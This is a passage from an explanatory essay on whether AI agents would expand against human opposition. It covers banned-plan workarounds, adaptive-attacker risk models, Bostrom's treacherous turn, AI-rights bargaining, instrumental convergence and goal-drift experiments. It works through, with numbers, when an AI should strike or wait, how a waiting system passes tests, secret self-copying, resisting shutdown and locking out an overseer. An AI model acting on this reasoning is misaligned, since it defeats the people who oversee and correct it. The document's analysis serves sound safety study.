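A haulage company's route planner, for example, sends lorries the quickest way across town, which is Elm Road at twelve minutes. Residents complain about the noise, so the company forbids Elm Road. The planner switches to Ash Road, which runs parallel, takes half a minute longer and has just as many houses. When the company forbids Ash Road too, the planner switches to Oak Road, which takes thirteen minutes. The ring road has no houses but takes seventeen minutes, so the planner will not choose it while any of the quicker side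 streets is open.

The program ranks routes by time, so it chooses Ash Road because it is the next fastest after Elm Road, not to annoy anyone or get round the rules. More generally, if people forbid a set of plans that includes the one an agent scores highest, the agent takes the highest-scoring plan outside that set. If the score leaves out the harm that people object to, the ban gives the agent no reason to prefer a less harmful plan.

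*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a behaviour people want to ban probably scored highly by the agent's standard, because the agent was doing it. Other plans that work similarly are therefore likely to score well.

Bans do sometimes work. The haulage company could forbid every side street if the town had only three, and the lorries would then take the ring road. Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he expects the problem to keep coming back:

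- The agent chooses actions by their consequences, or searches in some other way that can find a substitute serving the same purpose.
- There are too many possible plans for people to be sure that they have described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden one.
- People cannot fully specify which outcomes are good.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a program has a rule against playing in the centre, anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square plays the same part. Chess is too complicated to check this way, so it meets the second condition, but it fails the third. A win in chess can be defined exactly, so programmers do not have to keep adding rules about which positions are good. Even so, Yudkowsky suggests that if an early, weak chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason, and its programmers forbade this,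 it might start moving the queen to the left edge instead.

A broader rule can still miss things people care about. If the haulage company added ten minutes to the score of any route with houses on it, the ring road would become the best choice, but the program might still send lorries past a hospital that has no houses nearby. What people mean can be hard to write down. Yudkowsky points out that "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated. A program trained on human writing may have learned roughly what "residential" or "poisonous" means and why people care, but that helps only if it uses this knowledge when it scores its plans.

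Yudkowsky also warns that a patch may work until the agent gains new options. If the only side streets on the program's map are Elm Road, Ash Road and Oak Road, the three bans will seem to have solved the problem, and the company may stop checking. When a better map adds a fourth side street, the program will send lorries past houses again. He worries that developers under pressure to make today's system behave well will produce patches that fail once the system becomes more capable.

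He prefers rules that list what an agent may do. The haulage company, for example, could approve a set of lorry roads and bar the program from all others until someone had checked them. This is safer, but the program would miss good routes that nobody had thought to approve, and a company in a hurry might approve new roads without looking closely.

The same reasoning applies to expansion. Suppose people forbid an agent to copy itself onto office machines, but more copies would still help it do its job. Its next-best plan may be to rent machines elsewhere. If one copy can do the job almost as well, and renting costs more than the extra copies are worth, its next-best plan may be to stay where it is, in which case the ban works.

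### Is intelligence still a matter of luck?

So far, the solution has always been something the agent could predict or look up. Some obstacles may call for an idea that nobody has had. The online essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that intelligence has much less of an advantage over evolution there, because both "rely on dumb luck" to find anything genuinely new. The essay, a reply to people who expect an AI system to improve itself very quickly, compares intelligence to a searchlight and questions whether a brighter light would keep up if each new discovery lies farther away than the last.

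Simon took a similar view of how problem solving works, though he was more impressed by what it could do. He described all problem solving, even the most insightful, as "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity", and saw no need to assume any process more sophisticated than those of evolution. He attributed the selectivity to feedback from the environment and previous experience. He thought the closest thing to experience in evolution was reproduction, which preserves and multiplies successful designs.

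According to the essay, an intelligent agent can do several things that evolution cannot. It can think ahead, experiment deliberately, adopt solutions that others have found, and "jump fitness gaps", which means reaching a better design even though the intermediate steps bring no benefit.

A stone arch collapses unless all its stones are in place, so builders could not make one by adding stones one at a time and keeping whatever stood up by itself. Instead, they put up a wooden frame, lay the stones on it and then take the frame away. The frame is of no benefit until the arch is finished, but the builders put it up because they can predict that they will need it. Evolution cannot keep a useless change for the sake of a later one.

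Copying a solution can save even more time than looking ahead. Someone who learns the lock's combination from a person who has opened it needs only one try. Bacteria can copy solutions to some extent by picking up genes from other bacteria. But a planner, unlike a bacterium, can read about a defence it has never met and study how people dealt with a similar obstacle in another country or century.

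The essay's argument is stronger for discoveries that nobody could have planned. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928 after mould contaminated one of his dishes of bacteria. No model he had would have led him to expect it. But he recognised that the accident mattered, and other researchers later turned the mould's product into a medicine through years of deliberate work. Planning let them do far more with the lucky observation than they could have by waiting for another accident.

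The essay argues that intelligence cannot be far ahead of evolution, because aircraft still do not match birds and insects for energy efficiency or manoeuvrability. One reader replied that small things are stronger for their weight than large ones, so comparing an eagle with an airliner reveals little about which has the better design. The comparison also leaves out development time. The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903 and the first Boeing 747 in 1969, whereas birds took many millions of years to evolve. For an agent facing an obstacle, finding a workable solution quickly may matter more than finding an elegant one.

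The essay also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did so by playing against itself. This counts against the essay's doubts about learning programs, but chess suits planners unusually well. The rules gave AlphaZero an exact model of what each move would do, and every game ended with a clear result. An agent trying to expand through a company's network would have neither advantage.

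Some problems may also have no fast general solution. Another reader of the essay pointed out that designing circuit boards involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of places. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve every large case quickly. The reader added that the cases people meet in practice may be much easier than the worst ones, so this limit may matter less.

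How much luck matters therefore depends on the obstacle. The essay's argument is strongest against the claim that an AI system could keep making itself much more intelligent, because each improvement might require a discovery that nobody can foresee. The argument is weaker when an agent needs money for a server or permission to use an account, since people have found many ways of getting both and have written them down. A well-made cipher gives no sign that a key is partly correct, so if nobody knows a shortcut, even a very intelligent agent will have to guess the key or get it from someone who has it.

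## What changes when the obstacle is an opponent who responds?

A cipher stays the same however often someone tries to break it. But an administrator who notices an attempted break-in may change the passwords, and an intruder who notices the change may try something else. The two are then adaptive opponents, meaning that each adjusts to what the other does. Risk analysts disagree about whether methods developed for natural disasters and engineering failures work against adaptive opponents.

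### Earthquakes and attackers

If a town guards one bridge against saboteurs, they may attack another, so the chance of an attack on each bridge depends on how well the town has defended all of them. Strengthening a bridge against earthquakes, by contrast, does not make an earthquake more likely elsewhere.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers first used for systems such as nuclear reactors, estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. For terrorism, analysts often multiply the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack would succeed, and the harm a successful attack would cause. The US Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic methods in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the assessment for mathematical mistakes and for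 models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how the department had modelled terrorists' behaviour.

An attacker may even use the defender's own estimates to choose an attack. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work. The attacks the experts call most likely therefore never happen, whatever order the experts choose. A different attacker who has no idea what would work might copy whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict the attack as reliably as theirs.

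### Five ways in

Suppose a network has five routes in. Four each stop 99 per cent of attempts, and the fifth stops half. A worm that picks a route at random succeeds with probability (4 × 0.01 + 0.50) / 5, or 10.8 per cent. A planner that knows which route is weak succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

If the owners make the four strong routes stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the worm's chance falls only to 10.1 per cent. The planner's chance stays at 50 per cent because it would not have used those routes anyway.

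A planner may be unsure which route is weak. If it picks the weak one with probability q, its chance of success is 0.50q + 0.01(1 − q). The table compares the two ways the owners could spend their money.

| Chance of picking the weak route | Success at first | Strong routes raised to 99.9% | Weak route raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (misled) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% (no idea) | 10.8% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
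| 60% (good guess) | 30.4% | 30.0% | 6.4% |
| 100% (certain) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

A planner that doesn't know which route is weak does exactly as well as the worm. A planner that trusts a false map of the network does worse, since the worm finds the weak route one time in five. If both improvements cost the same, the owners should fix the weak route unless they are almost sure the planner will avoid it.

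An unsure planner can also learn by trying. If failed attempts have no consequences, it can try each route once, and it will get in 52 per cent of the time. With five random attempts it would get in 44 per cent of the time, and with five attempts on a route it knew to be weak, 97 per cent. If the owners remove any intruder after one failed attempt, the unsure planner has only its first guess, and its chance of getting in drops back to 10.8 per cent.

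### What the attacker can find out

A planner may investigate before it acts, and Brown and Cox show that this can change the best defence. In their example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides think attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance. Without defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defenders can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, cutting the deaths at either one to 200,000.

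If the attacker can learn nothing more, it will choose B, so the defenders should protect B heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B, and otherwise it uses A. Protecting only B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defenders should therefore protect both because the attacker can learn more, even though they know no more about the targets than before.

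Brown and Cox add that better information may deter an attacker. An attacker that could check both attacks would attack only when at least one would work, which is 72 per cent of the time. But it would also succeed more often, because gambling on B would work only 60 per cent of the time.

The success rates of past attacks can also mislead defenders. In another of their examples, 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded but only 11 per cent of type B attacks did, so the defenders might concentrate on stopping type A. But elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers most of the type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. If better defences against A drove everyone to B, both groups would succeed about twice as often.

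In a 2010 article that Brown and Cox criticized, Ezell and colleagues said they thought expected losses were a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a storm. According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Ezell complained that his article had already identified the limitations they raised. He also wanted intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know. Intelligence agencies do study their adversaries closely, but Brown and Cox replied that such estimates may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

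Ezell's side is right that probabilities can describe uncertainty about people as well as storms. Brown and Cox use them throughout and accept that the simple forecast is correct when the attacker can't learn enough to change its choice. The mistake is to estimate the chance of an attack once and then assume it will stay the same when the defences change.

### Planning for the worst attack

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like supply networks, often look for the defence with the least damaging worst case instead of guessing what the attacker will do. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) modelled an intelligent attacker and a defender who take turns and can see the relevant information. They applied these models to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a stretch of border in Arizona and an electricity network. They also ran exercises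 that used public data to look for weaknesses in real systems.

Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures*, describe two basic types of model. An attacker-defender model finds the attack that would hurt a system most, while a defender-attacker model plans defences against a known adversary. Combining them gives a defender-attacker-defender model, which in its usual form is:

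min over w, max over x, min over y of f(w, x, y)

Here w is the set of defences, x is the attack, y is the defender's response to it, and f gives the resulting damage. For example, an electricity company might choose which lines to protect, knowing that an attacker will cut the unprotected lines whose loss does the most damage and that the company can then reroute power through the rest.

The worst case for the five ways in is an attack on the weak route, so the owners should strengthen it until it is as good as the others. After that, improving only some of the routes will not help against an informed planner, because it will use whichever route is easiest, just as the lorries moved to the next side street when the company banned one.

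This approach can be too cautious if the real attacker knows little. An owner who faces a thousand random worms for every planner may do better to spend some of the money on cleaning up after worms.

### Waiting for better odds

A planner that foresees resistance can choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches a set threshold. Suppose that chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the attacker waits two days on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent increases the average wait to a hundred days and the success rate to 99.5 per cent. A long quiet period may therefore mean that the attacker is waiting for a better chance.

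In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a similar danger with AI the "treacherous turn". If an AI system wants something that people would not let it have, and pursues it while they can still switch the system off, they will probably stop it. The system therefore has a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to resist them.

Suppose an AI system that tries to expand against human opposition has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding now and would have a 60 per cent chance next year. If there is a 30 per cent chance that people will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent chance of success. If the chance of replacement is 90 per cent, waiting gives it only a 6 per cent chance, so it does better to act now. Frequent replacement can therefore lead a system to make its attempt earlier, when people are more likely to defeat it.

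A waiting system may look just like a harmless one. Suppose one system in ten is waiting, and 99 per cent of the waiting systems behave well throughout a test, as do all the harmless ones. A system that passes still has a 9.9 per cent chance of being a waiting one, down from 10 per cent, so the test provides almost no information. A virus may also behave differently in a laboratory, but not in order to pass a test. Code Red changed its behaviour on a set date, but only because its author had programmed it to.

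The argument for a treacherous turn depends on several assumptions. The system must have a goal that conflicts with what people want, and that goal must survive further training. It must understand that people would stop it, and care enough about a later result to give up whatever it could get now. It also has to hide its intentions without making a mistake, perhaps from people who can examine its internal workings. If there are many copies, one that acts early may reveal the others' intentions.

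Waiting also makes sense only if the system expects its chances to improve, and they will not if the defenders are getting stronger faster than it is. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that waiting is risky when whoever strikes first has an advantage, and that extra time to prepare is valuable only if the system can keep that advantage. None of this shows that any existing system is waiting, which is a question for experiments.

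### Agents with something to lose

People can also influence an agent through its foresight, because an agent that expects to fail may decide not to try. A hospital's preparations cannot deter a virus in this way. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters when the threat is an intelligent attacker, but has no role in risk assessment for safety systems.

Suppose an agent already has something worth 20 to it. Trying to seize more will leave it with 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. People can deter it by lowering that chance to 15 per cent, or by letting it have 60 instead of 20, so that it would need a chance above 60 per cent. An agent with nothing to lose will try however small its chance of success is.

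Defences can deter an agent only if it knows about them. Defenders may therefore want to advertise how strong their defences are while hiding anything that would help an intruder find a weak spot.

Deterrence and bargaining are closely related, because when both sides expect heavy losses from a fight, both can gain by making a deal instead. Goldstein explains this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using a standard theory of war. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and fighting would destroy 20 per cent of it, each can expect 40 per cent from war. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. More generally, if side A wins with probability p and war destroys a share d, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, so a deal can give each side what it expects from war and still leave d to divide between them.

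Goldstein nevertheless thinks there is a significant chance of war between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, and no split can give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, there is no earlier war to learn from, and either side may bluff.

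A change in relative power can also rule out a deal, even when both sides agree about their chances. Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing 100 units this year and 100 next year. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 per cent chance next year. The winner of a war now would control both years' units, and war would destroy a fifth of whatever is at stake. Fighting now is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 200 = 144 to humans. Peace is worth at most 128 to them. They could get up to 100 this year but no more than 28 next year, because the AI could then expect 72 from war. The AI might promise to take less, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

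Goldstein argues that off switches raise the same difficulty. Accepting an off switch weakens an AI in every later negotiation, so compromise is hard to reach.

### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law now leaves AI systems with very little to lose. A company owns its AI system and can delete it, and will want to if a replacement would serve it better. Threatening such a system with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. They describe the result with these illustrative payoffs:

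| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, "attack" includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

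A law against deleting AI systems might not be enough. It would give AIs more only by giving humans less, so AIs might expect humans to repeal it. Humans might also be unable to make the law generous enough. If a side that attacked alone gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving AIs the 1,000 they might get by fighting would leave humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

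Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in exchange for computing time. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce small trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades would give each side 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

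That figure counts future trades at full value. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, perhaps because the AI might lose its trading partner, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. The argument therefore works only if trades are frequent or valuable enough to outweigh the discount.

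The model also assumes that an attacker gives up everything it has gained from trade. If it could keep those gains, only the loss of future trade would deter it from attacking. An AI that expected to need humans less each year would have less and less to lose, which might bring back the treacherous turn.

Even valuable trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects the other to attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early would show AIs that humans intend to cooperate. They also accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work.

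A less powerful AI might use its earnings to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would also invest in defences such as an off switch, which could make an attack risky for the AI even if the switch worked only some of the time.

They would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because copying software is so easy that AIs could soon far outnumber people. If the copies worked together, trade might no longer give them enough reason to stay peaceful. But an AI could still copy itself in secret. If an extra copy is worth 10 to the AI and it would lose property worth 100 if caught, the rule deters it only if people would discover more than one in ten secret copies.

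## Why would an agent with some other goal want to expand?

A worm copies itself because its program makes it do so, but an agent might copy itself, or collect computers and money, because doing so helps with some unrelated goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself and acquire resources, unless its designers were very careful. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

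Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made much the same argument but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, and an agent could gather resources for similarly practical reasons.

### Two theses and five premises

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease.

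Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might not discover what is morally right and act on it. Beliefs alone may not motivate anyone, as David Hume thought. Even if they do, an agent could plan very well but lack the ability to grasp moral facts, or have another desire that overrides its moral beliefs. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

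His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. To get from there to an AI system that expands, the argument needs five premises:

1. An AI system can be very capable and have almost any final goal.
2. Some capable systems will choose their actions to serve a final goal that reaches into the future.
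3. For most goals of that kind, it helps to survive, to have more resources and to avoid interference.
4. A capable system will notice this.
5. Nothing else the system cares about, and no cost or risk, will outweigh the benefit.

Most of the dispute is about whether AI systems will have such goals at all, and whether anything will outweigh the benefits of expanding.

### A hundred thousand letters

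Suppose an archive holds 100,000 handwritten letters and will close in 100 days. An agent's only final goal is to have as many of the letters as possible correctly transcribed by then. It transcribes 1,000 a day and gets 80 per cent right, so it expects to finish with 80,000 correct transcriptions.

This goal gives the agent a reason to survive. If the archivist switches it off after 50 days and nobody takes over, only 40,000 letters will be right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The paper adds that survival helps the robot only until it has fetched the coffee. The archive agent has no use for survival after day 100, and it may have reason to give way sooner. If a newer program that gets 90 per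 cent right would take over on day 50, the total would be 85,000, compared with 80,000 if the agent stayed. The goal therefore gives the agent a strong reason to survive only if the agent expects to do more for the goal than its replacement would.

An agent also has reason to keep its goal unchanged. If the archivist plans to switch its goal from the letters to old newspapers on day 50, its current goal suffers as much as if she had switched it off. Bostrom considers this reason more basic than survival, because a program can move to another computer or leave a duplicate to carry on its work. The argument is strong for any agent that judges the change by its current goal. It does not apply to an agent whose final goal is to do whatever the archivist currently wants, because new instructions do not change that goal.

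An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by accepting a new one. If the archivist would otherwise delete the agent on day 50, it does better to accept a goal that splits its time equally between letters and newspapers, because it then ends up with 60,000 correct letters instead of 40,000. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats such changes to an agent's own final goal as counterexamples to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since whether the agent makes the change usually depends on how intelligent it is. Bostrom had already suggested that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

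If the agent makes copies, it has reason to check that they share its goal. Variation helps an evolving replicator, but a planner that wants letters transcribed would regard a copy that preferred to transcribe newspapers as a failure.

Better reasoning is useful when it improves the agent's results by more than the time spent acquiring it reduces them. Suppose the agent could study old handwriting and raise its accuracy to 95 per cent. If the study takes ten days, the agent will transcribe 90,000 letters and get 85,500 right, which is more than it would without studying. If the study takes more than about 16 days, the agent does better to start transcribing immediately. An archivist who can read the difficult words might make the study unnecessary. Bostrom lists reliable expert advice among several reasons why an agent might not want more intelligence. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose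 larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

More resources would help the agent too. With a second computer, it could finish in 50 days and spend the rest of the time checking doubtful words. This is probably the most general step in the argument, because almost any task goes better with more computing time or money. But a second computer is worth having only if it costs less than it contributes. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to acquire resources or that face equally powerful rivals. How many resources an agent would want also depends on its goal.

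Concluding that the agent would steal the computer requires further assumptions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that the chess robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. That follows if theft is the best way to get what it needs and its goal doesn't penalize theft. If the archivist would lend the agent a computer, asking her would be easier than stealing one.

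### Copies and interference

An agent could use a second computer without copying itself, for example by running an ordinary handwriting-recognition program on it. It could also move to a faster machine and remain a single copy. Copies are useful if the work divides easily, as it does with letters, or as a backup in case a computer fails. If each copy runs on its own computer, and each computer has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing before the deadline, the chance that at least one copy survives is 90 per cent with one copy, 99 per cent with two and 99.9 per cent with three.

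A power cut at the archive could stop all three at once. Omohundro expects agents to guard against such failures by spreading their copies over different places, and says they might also build other programs to act for them. But if the archivist would restart the agent from a saved file after a failure, that file provides most of the same protection without a second running copy. Copies also use computing time, may end up with different goals, and may alarm people who would have left a single copy alone. So an agent that wants resources will want copies only if they are a better use of those resources than the alternatives.

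The agent also has some reason to avoid interference. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the archivist will end the project halfway, the agent loses 8,000 correct letters on average. It could try to remove that risk by locking her out of the system. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that she would notice immediately and delete the agent, it would lose 24,000 letters on average by trying. Sending her a weekly progress report may be a better plan. She might also correct misread names, so some interference could help the agent.

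Omohundro imagines a chess robot that kills the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. He assumes that the roboticist won't give up and that the robot's goal gives no weight to murder. The robot must also expect the killing to succeed and see no easier way to stay switched on.

An agent may therefore want more resources without wanting copies of itself. It may also accept supervision while its owner stores copies of it in ten archives, or resist interference on one machine but have no use for a second one.

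### Would an agent pursue whatever helps it?

People have several goals, and the best way to achieve one may damage another. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He accuses Bostrom of moving too quickly from claiming that something would help agents achieve their goals to claiming that they would pursue it.

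Suppose the archive agent also cares about obeying the archivist, and obeying a shutdown order is worth as much to it as 50,000 correct letters. If shutting down on day 50 would mean 40,000 fewer correct letters, the agent obeys, but it would have reason to resist if obedience were worth only 30,000. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that we can't infer that an agent will probably try to survive just because survival helps with one of its goals. We also need assumptions about what else the agent values and how much.

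Other philosophers also think the general thesis is weaker than it looks. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Dmitri Gallow found a bias towards preserving desires and towards choices that leave more options for later, but no bias towards survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals. He warns that the claim may predict little, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

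Thorstad also doubts that language models would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. But Ngo and colleagues had already argued that understanding what developers want does not make a system adopt it as a goal, because training favours whatever earns a high score. A chat answer is also weak evidence of what an agent would do partway through a long task.

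Omohundro thought designers could counteract the drives by building in cooperative goals, backed by laws, so the disagreement with him is narrower than his chess robot example suggests. The open question is whether training reliably gives AI systems enough concern for other things to outweigh the benefits of expansion, including in situations their developers did not foresee.

### Must a capable system have a goal?

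Omohundro based his prediction partly on economic theory. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is to an agent. The agent maximizes expected utility if it chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. He argued that any agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximizer can waste resources in a similar way, and that a self-improving AI would try to remove all these weaknesses.

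In a summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, Riley Harris sets out three claims that, if true, would let people predict AI behaviour like this: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that people can predict what a maximizer would do. Bales argues that all three are false. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the second in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing strategies worse than others open to them.

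An agent might manage without a utility function. Suppose it cannot rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea, and adding €10 to either would not make it prefer that one. No utility function fits these preferences, because if the two holidays had equal value, the agent would prefer whichever came with the extra €10. Such an agent could lose €10 by swapping the mountains and €10 for the sea, and then the sea for the mountains alone. But it can prevent this with a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up.

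Even a proof that every capable agent maximizes some utility function would not show that such agents want to expand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that an agent that does nothing also maximizes a utility function, one that gives doing nothing the highest score. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have. It says a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

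AI systems might also do useful work without any broad goal. Eric Drexler, who had described gray goo in the 1980s, argued in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or designing a part. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. More computing power would help such a program find better moves, but it could not choose to stop someone from unplugging it, because that is not a chess move. This objection works for ordinary chess programs but is weaker for a language-model agent that can run commands on a real computer and was trained on text about off switches.

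*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the argument treats an agent as a single optimizer with one overriding goal. Humans are not like that, and a language model's answers may imply inconsistent values depending on the prompt.

### What might push AI systems towards goals

Grace (2021) responds to such doubts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and argues that consistency arguments still imply pressure toward goal-directed behavior, even if they do not prove that every advanced AI will have goals. An agent that keeps undoing its own work has a reason to become more consistent, whatever it cares about.

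Customer demand and the needs of training may give developers a stronger reason to build agents that plan. A company that buys separate services still has to pay someone to decide which to use, notice when one fails and try another. An agent that can run the whole job saves that work. Ngo and colleagues expect developers to build systems that plan towards goals because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks whose steps depend on one another.

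Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step of a task. If one failure ruins the task, it completes ten steps 35 per cent of the time and fifty steps about 0.5 per cent of the time. If it notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same odds, those figures rise to 90 and 61 per cent. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore favour systems that keep track of the result they need and try again, and more strongly as tasks get longer. Such training doesn't necessarily give them goals that last beyond the task.

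Ngo and colleagues argue that an AI system may pursue some goals beyond the tasks it was trained on. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, and also followed them in French. A system might similarly apply a goal it learned on short tasks to much longer ones.

Training could also turn a means into an end. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the agent was later tested with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Ngo and colleagues suggest that because many real tasks require resources, training might reinforce acquiring them as a goal in itself, which a system would pursue even when it didn't help with its assigned task. Thorstad replies that a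 language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake than a simple game-playing agent.

### How steadily do language-model agents hold a goal?

An agent that forgets its goal partway through a long plan to expand will not complete the plan. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested how far agents drifted from a goal in their instructions when they met competing goals or had spent time on an instrumental goal. The tests could run to more than 100,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and their surroundings pushed them towards a different goal.

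Later agents drifted less from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal.

This matters for copying, because a new copy may start from its predecessor's record. Omohundro expected agents to guard their goals carefully, but these agents often adopted a changed goal from a record they could read. The same researchers warn that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal for its main one. An agent told to rent servers for a project might keep renting them after the project no longer needs them.

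*Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' difficulty in holding a goal over long tasks currently limits the danger from deception. A model that becomes more reliable at its assigned work may therefore also become better at pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have. In the trading experiment, agents received their goal in writing, so the results do not show whether they would keep any goal without instructions.

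## Which goals lead to expansion without limit?

Even an agent with a stable goal may soon have all the resources it can use. The agent with 100,000 letters to transcribe would benefit from a second computer and perhaps from a tenth, but once it has nearly every letter right, more computers would add almost nothing. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible would never reach that point. How far an agent would expand depends on whether it can fully satisfy its goal, how far the goal extends in space and time, how the agent treats risk, what else it values, and how likely it is to succeed.

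### Two bets

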